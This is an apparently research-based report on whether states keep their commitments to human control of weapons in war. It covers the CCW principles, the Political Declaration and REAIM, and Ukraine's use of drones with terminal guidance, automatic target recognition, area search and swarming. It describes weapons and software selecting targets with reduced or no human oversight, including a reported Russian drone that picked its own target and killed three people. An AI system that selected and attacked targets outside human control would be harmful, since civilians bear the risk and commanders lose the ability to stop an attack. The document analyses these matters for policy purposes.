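# National commitments on human control of weapons in wartime: Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan

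## Human control of weapons and the promises states make about it

Human control of weapons is the principle that people, rather than machines, should decide whom an armed force attacks and when. For most of history nobody needed to state it, because a weapon such as a rifle does nothing until a person uses it. Software can now recognise a truck in a video image and steer a drone into it, which has made the principle a matter of policy. Since 2019 governments have made promises about it in Geneva, at the UN in New York, at summits, and in the rules they give their own soldiers. Diplomats drafted most of the international promises away from the fighting. Whether such promises last once a state is fighting for its survival, or expects to, has practical consequences in Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan.

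### Where a person stands in an attack

Armies divide an attack into steps. Their lists differ, but a short version has five: find a possible target, identify it, decide whether to attack it, strike it, and assess the result. For example, a small drone with a camera and an explosive charge flies over a road behind enemy lines. Its camera picks up a moving shape, which is identified as an army truck and not an ambulance or a farmer's van. The next step is to decide whether to attack the truck now, given who else is on the road. If so, the drone dives at it, and a second drone flies over to check whether the truck is still moving.

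Software can perform any of these steps. If the operator studies the video, concludes that the vehicle is an army truck and orders the attack, there is a human in the loop: a person must approve each attack before it happens. That remains so when the drone has terminal guidance, meaning onboard software that steers it through the last stretch to a target, usually one a person has chosen. The operator marks the truck from several hundred metres away and the software keeps following it even if the radio link drops. (A harder case: the truck passes behind some trees and the software locks on to a different truck on the far side. The operator approved an attack, but not on that vehicle.)

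If the drone picks out a truck and begins its attack unaided, while the operator watches and can call it off, the human is "on the loop". According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019), such a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of intervening, such as a communication link. War makes all three harder to secure. A diving drone may leave the supervisor only a few seconds, and once the enemy jams the radio, the supervisor can no longer stop the attack and may not be able to see it.

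With a human out of the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets and nobody can approve or stop the attack. The operator might assign a drone two kilometres of road and half an hour, tell it to attack any army truck, and lose contact at take-off. A person has still chosen the road, the time and the type of target, and much of the diplomatic argument is about how far such choices amount to control. In the UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the elements of control that governments considered include limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, and the ability to interrupt or deactivate the system. The operator in this example has set limits but cannot interrupt the drone. Several governments added that nominal human input, an action with no real effect on how the machine selects or engages its target, is not enough.

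Many states and the Red Cross ask for "meaningful human control", a standard under which a person understands the attack and can shape or stop it. Meeting this standard depends on more than whether the person is in, on or out of the loop. An operator who approves a blurred shape after two seconds is in the loop but has very little meaningful control. A commander who sends an autonomous drone against a column of tanks in an empty desert may understand the attack better, though she cannot stop it. Partly for this reason, some governments object to any single standard for all weapons. Those who defend one reply that without it every army will decide for itself whether its control is adequate.

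### Weapons that choose targets and software that suggests them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States disagree on the exact definition, which determines the weapons a promise covers. Several governments told the UN Secretary-General that the term should exclude automatic air and missile defences, since they are defensive, follow deterministic rules and have served for decades without legal controversy. Russia wanted to exclude more. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, its delegation argued in 2018 for discussing future weapons with advanced AI and leaving aside highly automated ones already in service. India suggested in 2019 that the ability to learn, or to redefine its own mission, should be a key characteristic of an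 autonomous weapon. Under a definition that narrow, a state could promise never to use autonomous weapons and still send a drone to find and attack targets along two kilometres of road, provided the drone could not learn or redefine its mission.

Newspapers, by contrast, tend to count too many weapons as autonomous. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, includes drones in Ukraine, Lebanon and Iran among the autonomous weapons now in growing use, although a drone whose pilot chooses its targets does not meet the definition. The experts negotiating in Geneva provisionally define an autonomous weapon, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In 2019 they also accepted that autonomy is a spectrum, with no clear line between semi-autonomous and fully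 autonomous weapons.

A decision-support system is software that suggests or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. For example, an analyst might receive a list of buildings that the software links to enemy fighters, an officer might approve one, and a pilot might drop an ordinary guided bomb on it. Every such attack has a human in the loop, but there is a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Steene and Jenks, who advise the US military on autonomous weapons and the law of war, describe people agreeing with the system by reflex, without applying their own judgement to the circumstances, in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). In the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), governments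 raised the related worry that AI speeds up the whole cycle from observation to action, which leaves less time to think.

An army can lose human control of its weapons without fielding autonomous ones and without contradicting anything its diplomats said in Geneva. The talks there concern weapons that select their own targets, not software that advises officers.

### What the international texts ask of states

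The oldest forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. It works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. In 2019 its members adopted 11 guiding principles, which Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin reprint in full. Under these principles, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other. Humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States must place the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon before they adopt it.

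Only one principle, the last added to the list, deals directly with the relation between person and machine. It provides that human–machine interaction "may take various forms" and may occur at various stages of a weapon's life, as long as the weapon's use is lawful. States should consider the operational context and the weapon's capabilities when deciding how much interaction is enough. Careful programming and thorough testing might satisfy this principle. It is vague because states could not otherwise agree. Most delegations wanted the words "human control", while the United States preferred "human judgement" and, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin recount, had "human control" removed as a stand-alone phrase from the group's 2019 report. France and Germany nonetheless presented the list as a political declaration, a relabelling that Article 36 (2019), a British disarmament group, criticised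 at the time.

The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) applies to all military AI, including decision-support systems as well as weapons. Endorsing states commit to ten measures, each phrased as something states "should" do. Senior officials should oversee high-consequence applications; armies should train the people who use or approve AI systems to understand the systems' limits and resist automation bias; engineers should build in ways to detect unintended behaviour and disengage a system that shows it. None of the ten measures requires human approval of an attack. Steene and Jenks, one of whom helped to develop the text, acknowledge that it creates no new legal duty, and they quote a US fact sheet according to which it preserves the right of self-defence. A state under attack would therefore have considerable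 latitude under the declaration.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced three voluntary documents, in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The Seoul text, from REAIM (2024), commits its supporters to "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. It is much firmer on nuclear weapons, calling human control crucial for all actions that inform or execute a decision to use them. The Spanish text, from REAIM (2026), is more practical, with recommendations on audit trails, incident reports and training before operational use. It also calls for decision-support systems to "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". It omits the nuclear passage and has fewer supporters. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted more than 60 endorsements for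 the Seoul document and 40 for the Spanish one in the weeks after the summit, with neither the United States nor China among the 40. The list later grew to 45 states, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

The UN General Assembly joined the effort with resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), stressing the urgency of the problem and asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then called for a binding treaty by 2026 (Klare and Liang, *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, 2024). By December 2025 the Assembly was asking the CCW's members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). A parallel series of resolutions deals with military AI more broadly and has so far led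 to a report and to informal exchanges in Geneva.

None of these texts forbids autonomous weapons, but a stricter one is under discussion. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises the draft before the Geneva experts in September 2026. The draft combined prohibitions with regulations and specified what human judgement and control involve: limits on target type, area, time and number of engagements, a rule that only a human may change the mission, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. These requirements are specific enough for an operator to check, unlike "appropriate human involvement". But the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 only gave the experts two more years of drafting and left open whether the result will be legally binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short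 of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### How firmly a promise binds

When governments speak of their "commitment" to human control, they may mean anything from a treaty to a sentence in an interview. The table ranks the main kinds of commitment from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of commitment | Whom it binds | How the state gets out of it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The state, under international law | Formal withdrawal, usually after a notice period | The duty in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions to review new weapons |
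| Military order | Soldiers and officials, under discipline | A new order, which it may keep secret | The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems |
| Voluntary declaration | Nobody in law; the state risks its reputation | It withdraws its endorsement, or quietly does nothing | The Political Declaration; the REAIM documents |
| UN statement | Nobody in law; the state puts a position on record | A different statement the following year | A submission to the Secretary-General; a vote for a resolution |
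| Ministerial remark | The speaker, for as long as people remember it | Another remark, or another minister | An interview or a speech at a trade fair |

The 11 guiding principles fall between a voluntary declaration and a UN statement. Treaty members adopted them, which gives them some weight, but did so "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

The table lists commitments in order of legal force, which is a poor guide to their effect. A treaty may never reach a drone operator in a form she can use, whereas a military order sets out what she is allowed to do. The American directive, for example, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that specified senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But the department that issued the directive can rewrite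 it without asking any other country.

Strong language is an even poorer guide. In December 2025 the General Assembly "demanded", in the words of the United Nations press service, that humans keep control of the command systems of nuclear weapons. Few verbs in UN resolutions are stronger, but RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against the 2025 resolution on AI and nuclear weapons or abstained.

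International humanitarian law, the most firmly binding law here, requires states to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid excessive civilian harm, but it does not explicitly require a human to approve each strike. The texts that describe the human role in some detail are voluntary. A government can therefore obey the binding rules as it interprets them and still do things the voluntary texts discourage, which makes it harder to hold a state to its word.

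### How to tell whether a state has kept its promise

A commitment under pressure can have one of three outcomes, and each leaves signs an outsider can look for. Suppose a defence ministry enters a war with an existing rule that a person makes the decision to strike.

- Holding means that words and practice both stay. The rule remains in force, and the ministry's contracts, its training and the accounts of its operators all show a person approving each truck before the drone attacks it.
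- Reinterpreting means that the words stay but come to permit more. The ministry buys drones that hunt along a road by themselves, and its lawyers explain that the officer who chose the road made the decision to strike. The sign is an official citing the old sentence in defence of a practice that it would once have ruled out.
- Abandoning means that the state drops the words or openly acts against them. It repeals the rule, withdraws from the declaration, or announces that its drones may now attack without a person's approval.

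A fourth possibility, which critics of a government at war often overlook, is that the state never made the promise they accuse it of breaking. The ministry may have undertaken only to obey international humanitarian law. In that case, its hunting drones may be unlawful or reckless, but using them breaks no promise about human control. Establishing that a state broke such a promise requires a text, from before the disputed conduct, in which that state accepted that specific duty. A resolution it voted against or a declaration it did not endorse does not count.

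Reinterpretation is the hardest of these to establish, because many of the texts allow flexibility. Both the guiding principles and the 2026 REAIM document make the proper degree of human involvement depend on the operational context, and the REAIM document also lists fatigue, risks and benefits as factors. Operational context can include heavy jamming or an exhausted brigade with too few pilots. A government that reduces the human role for such reasons can argue that it is applying the text as written, and on the wording alone it may be right. Showing that the meaning has changed requires an earlier statement of what the government took "appropriate" to mean, and many governments have never given one.

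A state's conduct in combat is harder to observe than its public statements. Resolutions, endorsement lists and submissions to the UN are public, so anyone can compare them from year to year. Information about combat comes mostly from journalists, interviews with soldiers, and manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in what they report. A single unit's breach of orders is also little evidence of the state's commitment, unless the unit's superiors learn of the breach and let it continue.

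### Three states under pressure

Ukraine has fought a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022. It belongs to the UN and the CCW, sent its views on military AI to the Secretary-General in 2025, and endorsed the REAIM document of 2026. Israel has been at war since the Hamas attack of October 2023, first in Gaza and then also in Lebanon and against Iran. It also belongs to the UN and the CCW and submitted its views in 2024 and 2025, but it is not on the Spanish government's list of REAIM endorsers. Both states can sign almost any commitment open for signature, so a missing signature from either is at least some evidence that it chose not to sign.

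Taiwan is at peace but under threat from the People's Republic of China, which claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan has been outside the UN since 1971, when the General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing. It therefore cannot vote on resolutions and is not among the member and observer states whose views the Secretary-General collects. It cannot join the CCW either, because the Secretary-General is the treaty's depositary and follows the Assembly on who counts as a state. The voluntary declarations also appear closed to Taiwan. Kosovo, which is not a UN member, was on the U.S. State Department's list of endorsers in November 2023, when none of the three states considered here was. But the United States recognises Kosovo as a state and has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and the countries that hosted the REAIM summits do not recognise Taiwan either.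 Taiwan can therefore make promises about human control only on its own, through its laws, its orders to its forces, or its ministers' remarks.

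## Why jamming and a shortage of soldiers push targeting onto the drone

The most common strike drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap quadcopter whose pilot wears goggles showing its camera view. Small drones of this and related types cause about 80 percent of battlefield casualties, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study that draws on 38 interviews. An FPV pilot controls every step of an attack while the radio link lasts. But jamming often breaks the link, and Ukraine has too few soldiers to give every drone a skilled pilot. The remedies for these problems differ in how much of the pilot's judgement they transfer to software.

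### How the pilot loses the drone

An FPV drone depends on two radio signals, one that carries the pilot's commands out and one that brings the picture back. A jammer overpowers both with noise on the same frequencies. Portable jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. At 60 kilometres an hour, the speed one soldier gave Molloy, an attacking drone covers that distance in 12 to 18 seconds, so the pilot loses the picture just when she has to aim. Larger jammers cover much wider areas and can cut the link before any target comes into view. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones.

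Terrain can break the link even without jamming, because a drone that dives behind a hill or a row of houses loses the signal. A working link can still lag by two or three seconds, as CSIS notes, and in that time a truck doing 40 kilometres an hour moves 22 to 33 metres.

Both sides first responded by changing frequencies. The pilot still made the decisions, but the change helped only temporarily because each side then jammed the new frequencies. By late 2024, jammers had spread from the most valuable equipment to trenches and ordinary vehicles, according to *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor.

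### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam. Molloy dates the first documented Russian use to 7 March 2024 and the first Ukrainian copy to a week later. One manufacturer told her that his company had built such a drone in 2022, but that 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. In January 2026 the usual range was 15 to 25 kilometres. Later reports put it at 40 to 50 kilometres, and at up to 65 for some Russian drones.

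A pilot who controls the drone through a cable still makes every decision. She finds a truck, identifies it, decides to attack it, steers the drone into it, and can turn away in the last second if a child runs into the road. She has more control than she had by radio, because the video no longer cuts out near the ground. Soldiers fly these drones down stairwells and into basements, where a radio-controlled drone would lose contact at once.

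The spool of cable is heavy, so the drone can carry less explosive, and the cable catches on trees. In the wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region, Russian drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Each drone also still needs a trained pilot's full attention from launch to impact.

### Terminal guidance on a target the pilot picked

Another way around jamming is terminal guidance, which lets the drone fly the last stretch without its radio link. The manufacturers CSIS interviewed named VGI-9 as one of the most widely used systems. The pilot flies the drone to the area, searches for a target on the video feed, confirms it by eye and locks on. The software then steers the dive without further input. If the radio still works, the pilot can make small corrections, such as steering towards a tank's thinner armour. A module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian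 company, works similarly. The pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target, such as a truck, and the software follows it as it moves. Because the pilot can lock on before the drone enters the jammed area, a portable jammer loses most of its effect.

The pilot still identifies the target and decides to attack it, but she no longer aims the drone and cannot call off the attack once the link drops. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, from August 2026, presents it as an advantage that the drone can hit its target after losing contact with the operator. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour takes half a minute to reach a target locked from 500 metres away, and a full minute from one kilometre. Nobody may be able to intervene in that time, even if a bus pulls up beside the truck.

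An artillery shell cannot be recalled either, but it lands near where the gunner aimed it, and few people would say that the gunner has lost control of it. Guidance software can switch targets in flight. Combat footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and strike a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The same error beside a busy road could kill people whom no operator had chosen to attack.

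The best-known drone with this function is the Bumblebee, a quadcopter from Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In a December 2025 report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, C. J. Chivers of the New York Times described one attacking a warehouse in Borysivka that Russian soldiers were using. Human-piloted drones had missed the building. The Bumblebee's software kept the building in view, adjusted speed and heading, and flew the drone into an outer wall. Chivers could not establish whether the explosion hurt anyone.

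### How much guidance improves the hit rate

CSIS reports that machine guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, 15 and 75 percent, each hit takes an average of about 6.7 drones without machine guidance and 1.3 with it. This roughly agrees with another figure in the study, that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

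The benefit of guidance depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. Over ten hits, guidance saves 12 drones for a pilot with a 40 percent hit rate, who would otherwise need 25, and 54 drones for a pilot with a 15 percent hit rate. In July 2024, an official told Reuters that most units hit 30 to 50 percent of their targets and new pilots as little as 10 percent, and he named jamming as the main cause of the low rates. He forecast that AI would achieve about 80 percent.

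In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025), Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the government's defence technology cluster Brave1, put the cost of a simple targeting module at about $150. At that price, modules for 13 drones cost about $2,000. They pay for themselves if each of the 54 drones saved costs more than about $40. A skilled pilot saves only 12 drones, so each would have to cost more than about $170. This assumes that the module works as well as CSIS was told.

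Automated targeting on drones often failed in 2024 and 2025. Euromaidan Press reports that soldiers first used it on a large scale in March 2024, but that interest collapsed by June, after a company sold cheap kits without training and soldiers saw the guidance fail. Many pilots concluded that the money was better spent on another drone. A pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade called the technology "still raw" and said it performed poorly against vehicles on uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia brigade, said that the software made errors around trees and mistook shiny puddles for vehicles, and he found it most useful when a target was already on fire. The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither army was using AI drones at scale.

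CSIS based its figures on interviews with officials, operators and manufacturers rather than on published counts of launches and hits. The 70 to 80 percent figure is therefore best read as what good systems achieve in favourable conditions. A hit means only that the drone struck somewhere on the tank or trench, which may damage the target without destroying it.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between January and September 2026. The ministry gave neither the starting number nor the number of misses, so the increase could come from better guidance or from more guided drones. According to DroneXL (2026), a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee promises direct hits more than 70 percent of the time, though the seller has an interest in a high figure. A Russian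 Telegram channel credits the Hornet, a longer-range drone also attributed to Swift Beat, with a success rate above 80 percent, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. The channel has less reason to exaggerate the success of a Ukrainian weapon, but it is unlikely to know how many Hornets took off and never arrived.

### Software that finds the target

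With terminal guidance alone, the pilot has to spot the truck herself. Automatic target recognition software does part of that work by scanning the picture, marking objects that resemble targets, and labelling them. The Ukrainian company ZIR sells a module that distinguishes classes including infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, and can lock on from a kilometre away. On the Hornet, the software highlights objects and an operator approves one before the drone attacks, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet.

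The pilot now decides only whether to accept the software's suggestion. She no longer searches for the target and may not really identify it. A soldier quoted in Martyshchenko's Radio Svoboda report *«Знайшов – уразив»* (2026) calls the technology "super" because you may not even see the target yourself, while the AI detects it from a kilometre away and puts a square around it. But a pilot who cannot see the object has nothing to check the software against. Although she is in the loop, her approval amounts to trusting the software's label. That label describes what the object looks like, so "truck" does not tell her whether it carries shells or families leaving a village.

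Estimates of the range at which target recognition works vary widely. CSIS reports an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two in ideal conditions. Two months later, a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Different cameras may explain some of the gap. Many FPV drones still use analogue video, which is cheap but blurred, and the blur limits what a recognition program can identify.

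Accounts of the same weapon conflict too. *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (June 2026), an opinion piece in The Straits Times, describes Hornets attacking supply routes around Mariupol "without human intervention". UNITED24 Media describes an operator who approves the target and keeps control through a Starlink satellite link. Its account is more detailed and explains how an operator could intervene so far behind the front. UNITED24 Media is state-backed and has an interest in saying that a person approves each strike, but the opinion piece offers no evidence that the strikes went unapproved, and it may be describing only the final dive.

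### Search within an assigned area

A pilot can lock a drone on to a truck only if her link to the drone lasts until she sees the truck. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in the summer of 2024 that Russian jammers stood along the front line instead of beside the targets, which made it hard to keep contact with drones after launch. VGI-9 can partly solve this by holding a drone's height, speed and direction through the jammed area, so that the pilot can take over again on the far side. If the link does not come back, the drone is wasted unless its software can find a target without the pilot.

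Jamming begins to shift the choice of target to the drone, as well as the steering. A person still sets the area, the time and the types of target, but nobody checks what is next to a particular truck before the drone strikes it, and without a link nobody can intervene. Makarchuk told Euromaidan Press that Brave1 was already planning for a front line with no connection between pilot and drone.

In March 2025 the Ukrainian company ZIR was still developing drones that would search a specified zone without communications, and another, The Fourth Law, hoped that pilots would one day need only to launch a drone and mark a point on the map. In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, announced that Brave1 had tested in battle a carrier drone that could use two smaller drones to find and strike targets up to 300 kilometres away. The Institute for the Study of War considered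 it unclear how autonomous the system really was. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report, which surfaced in June 2026, claiming that a Ukrainian unit had already used drones without human oversight near Chasiv Yar in 2024.

The reports about Russia are more specific. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described Russian drones flying in groups of up to six that detected, classified and selected targets with no operator to authorise the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day in test configurations. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had selected its target itself. Wreckage can show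 what the software was able to do, but it is weaker evidence of what an operator did during that flight.

### One operator for several drones

These functions free a pilot for other work only if she can look away from one drone to attend to another. According to Euromaidan Press, pilots struggle to fly more than five drones at once. Software from the company Swarmer lets a group of drones determine among themselves which one strikes first, and rearranges the attack if one fails. By 2025 Ukrainian forces had used it in more than a hundred missions. Firstpost's *Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to attack Russian military* (2025) describes a group of three.

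The operator of such a group can still choose the target and order the attack, but she gives up control over the timing, the order of strikes and possibly the decision to strike again. Suppose the first drone disables a truck and a medic runs to the driver. A pilot flying the second drone by hand would see the medic and could turn away. An operator watching five screens might not notice, and the second drone may already be diving. If the operator only assigns an area and each drone searches for targets on its own, she does not choose the individual targets either.

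### Too few pilots

Ukraine has fewer people than Russia and cannot replace its losses as easily. The officials and manufacturers who spoke to CSIS wanted machines to take over from soldiers in direct combat, an aim the study calls "an existential necessity". Drone pilots work outside the front trench, but they come from the same limited supply of soldiers, they get tired, and Russian forces hunt them.

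The number of drones Ukraine uses makes its shortage of pilots worse. Molloy puts that number at more than 200,000 a month in 2025. Not all of them were FPV strike drones, but if 200,000 had been, a hit rate of 15 percent would have produced 30,000 hits. If terminal guidance raised the rate to 75 percent, 40,000 drones would produce the same number of hits and take a fifth of the pilots' time. Terminal guidance thus eases the shortage even though each drone still needs a pilot.

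Autonomous features also shorten operators' training. Flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice because the pilot has to control height, speed and three kinds of rotation at once. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. This lets an army turn far more of its soldiers into drone operators, but it also means that less experienced people decide whether to strike. A soldier can learn to operate the features in half an hour, but learning to tell an army truck from a farmer's on a blurred screen takes longer. New operators therefore rely most on the software's suggestions and are least able to notice when those suggestions are wrong.

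Jamming and the shortage of soldiers therefore create somewhat different needs. Because of portable jammers, armies need drones that can finish an attack alone, and terminal guidance meets that need while leaving the choice of target to a person. Because pilots are scarce, armies also need each drone to take less human attention, and that need has no obvious limit. An army that has gone from one pilot per drone to one for every five would gain again by going to one for every fifty.

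### Russian drones with the same functions

The two armies have been copying each other for years. Russia introduced image-based guidance on the Lancet-3 in 2023, and in February 2024 Fedorov promised a Ukrainian equivalent. In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone. They say it strikes without contact with the pilot after an operator has chosen the target. As described, it leaves people the same decision as VGI-9 does.

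Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, predicts that by 2027 people will be fully or partly removed from both controlling drones and choosing targets. He thinks Ukraine has to master the technology before Russia does. Ukraine would have the same trouble with jamming and recruitment even if Russia renounced such weapons, and a Russian drone that selects its own targets does not make a Ukrainian drone any better at hitting trucks, so competition is a weaker reason for machine targeting than it may seem. But if one side can launch drones without finding a pilot for each, the other side's shortage of pilots becomes a greater disadvantage. Competition also makes restraint harder to defend at home, because each Russian strike like the one in Zaporizhzhia gives Ukrainians reason to ask why their country should hold back.

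### What was in regular use by late 2026

The table covers Ukrainian and Russian forces together, and the functions can be combined on one drone.

| Method | What a person still decides | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Everything, up to the moment of impact | Regular, on both sides |
| Terminal guidance | Which target to attack, and whether to attack it | Regular and growing |
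| Automatic recognition with approval | Whether to accept the target that the software marks | In combat use on some drones; reliability varies with terrain and camera |
| Search within an assigned area | The area, the time and the types of target | Tests and isolated reports, more of them Russian than Ukrainian |
| One operator for several drones | Usually the target and the order to attack | Small groups in combat; large swarms still experimental |

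Terminal guidance is the function that has most clearly come into regular use. In 2024 the Ukrainian military ordered 10,000 drones with AI functions, when the country was making nearly 2 million drones a year. In 2025 Chivers found drones with autonomous features already in daily combat use. By August 2026 Ukrainian units were using more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision, according to the Ministry of Defence, which wants such functions on every drone at the front. The scepticism of mid-2025 was justified at the time but is now out of date.

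The evidence for weapons that operate entirely without a pilot is much thinner. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew on more than a dozen interviews and concluded that no single weapon yet navigated, detected, selected and struck without a pilot. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, the weapons specialist McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September that a battlefield dominated by such drones "has not yet arrived", though she thought it plausible within a few years. An isolated attack like the one reported in Zaporizhzhia is compatible with her view.

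### Whether cable makes machine targeting unnecessary

Because a fibre-optic cable defeats jamming and leaves every decision to the pilot, it might seem to remove the need for software that picks targets. Some Ukrainians with experience of both technologies prefer cable. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that cable had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting, which often failed in unusual situations. Russia had scaled up cable, the simpler solution, while Ukrainian companies worked on AI-based targeting, the harder one. In 2025 a Ukrainian company commander also said the forces were concentrating on fibre-optic drones.

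The argument is sound against jamming within the cable's range, because a pilot with a cable can attack a truck ten kilometres away through the heaviest jamming and watch it until impact. In open country at that distance, a commander who says that jamming forced him to let the software choose has to explain why he did not use a cable, or a drone that locks on to a target the pilot has picked. He may have good reasons, such as a wood in the way or a shortage of spools, but these are problems of terrain and supply rather than jamming.

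Cable helps less at longer range. The Hornet targets Russian supply routes 30 to 120 kilometres behind the front, mostly beyond the distances reported for cable. UNITED24 Media says a satellite link keeps the Hornet's operator in contact there, but human approval then depends on a radio link again.

Fibre-optic cable does not ease the shortage of pilots, because a drone flown by cable takes as much of a pilot's time and skill as a radio-controlled one. By 2026 both armies had plenty of experience with cable, yet the Ministry of Defence was still trying to put AI on every front-line drone. Even if cables worked perfectly, the ministry would still have a reason to do this, because a cable does not let one soldier do the work of five.

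## What Ukraine buys and what it requires of the operator

An army's purchases are good evidence of its intentions, because it could have spent the money on something else. This evidence is especially useful in Ukraine's case, because the country has written down little about its plans for military AI. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* found no long-term strategy or unified vision for AI in defence. According to CSIS's study of drones, the aim of replacing soldiers with machines already guides what commanders buy, though it is not official policy.

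Purchases are weaker evidence of what the operator has to do. Ukraine could buy drones with guidance software whether or not it requires the pilot to confirm every target. To find out whether it does, one needs the technical requirements, or at least an account of the tests a product had to pass.

### How a drone reaches a unit

Development often begins with a grant from Brave1, which has made more than 1,000 grants worth UAH 6.2 billion since 2023, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Brave1 вже профінансував українські defense-розробки на 6,2 млрд грн* (2026). The average grant is about UAH 6 million, or roughly $150,000. Brave1 also runs field trials, one of which included eight manufacturers, according to the Defence Ministry's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials*. Many projects have yet to reach the army. In April 2026, Brave1 had more than 300 AI developments on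 its register, while just over 70 AI systems were in use at the front, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine builds AI-driven defense ecosystem as over 200 companies develop drone technologies*.

The next step is codification, in which the Defence Ministry gives a product an official designation in line with NATO standards and accepts it for service. The ministry approved 140 drone designs in the first nine months of 2024. CSIS explains that the ministry also classes guidance modules as separate components, so the army can buy the chip and its software without buying a new drone. The procurement agency signs some contracts for new products that are still being codified, but attaches a condition to the advance payment, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Тактичні ракети, літаки та 5 000 пікапів* (2026).

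The Defence Procurement Agency has been the only body handling central contracts since 1 January 2026, as Rozouvan reported in *Ukraine showcases new procurement system with UAV acquisition changes* (2026). It signed drone contracts worth UAH 333.6 billion in the first half of the year, twice as much as in the same months of 2025, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026) gives the total in dollars. FPV drones made up the largest share. The ministry gave no separate figure for drones with AI.

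Under a procedure from March 2026, the ministry's digital systems collect combat data and rank drones by their results. The General Staff uses the ranking and requests from units to decide which types to buy and in what quantities, and the agency then contracts for them. For some types, the agency holds closed tenders against specifications from the General Staff.

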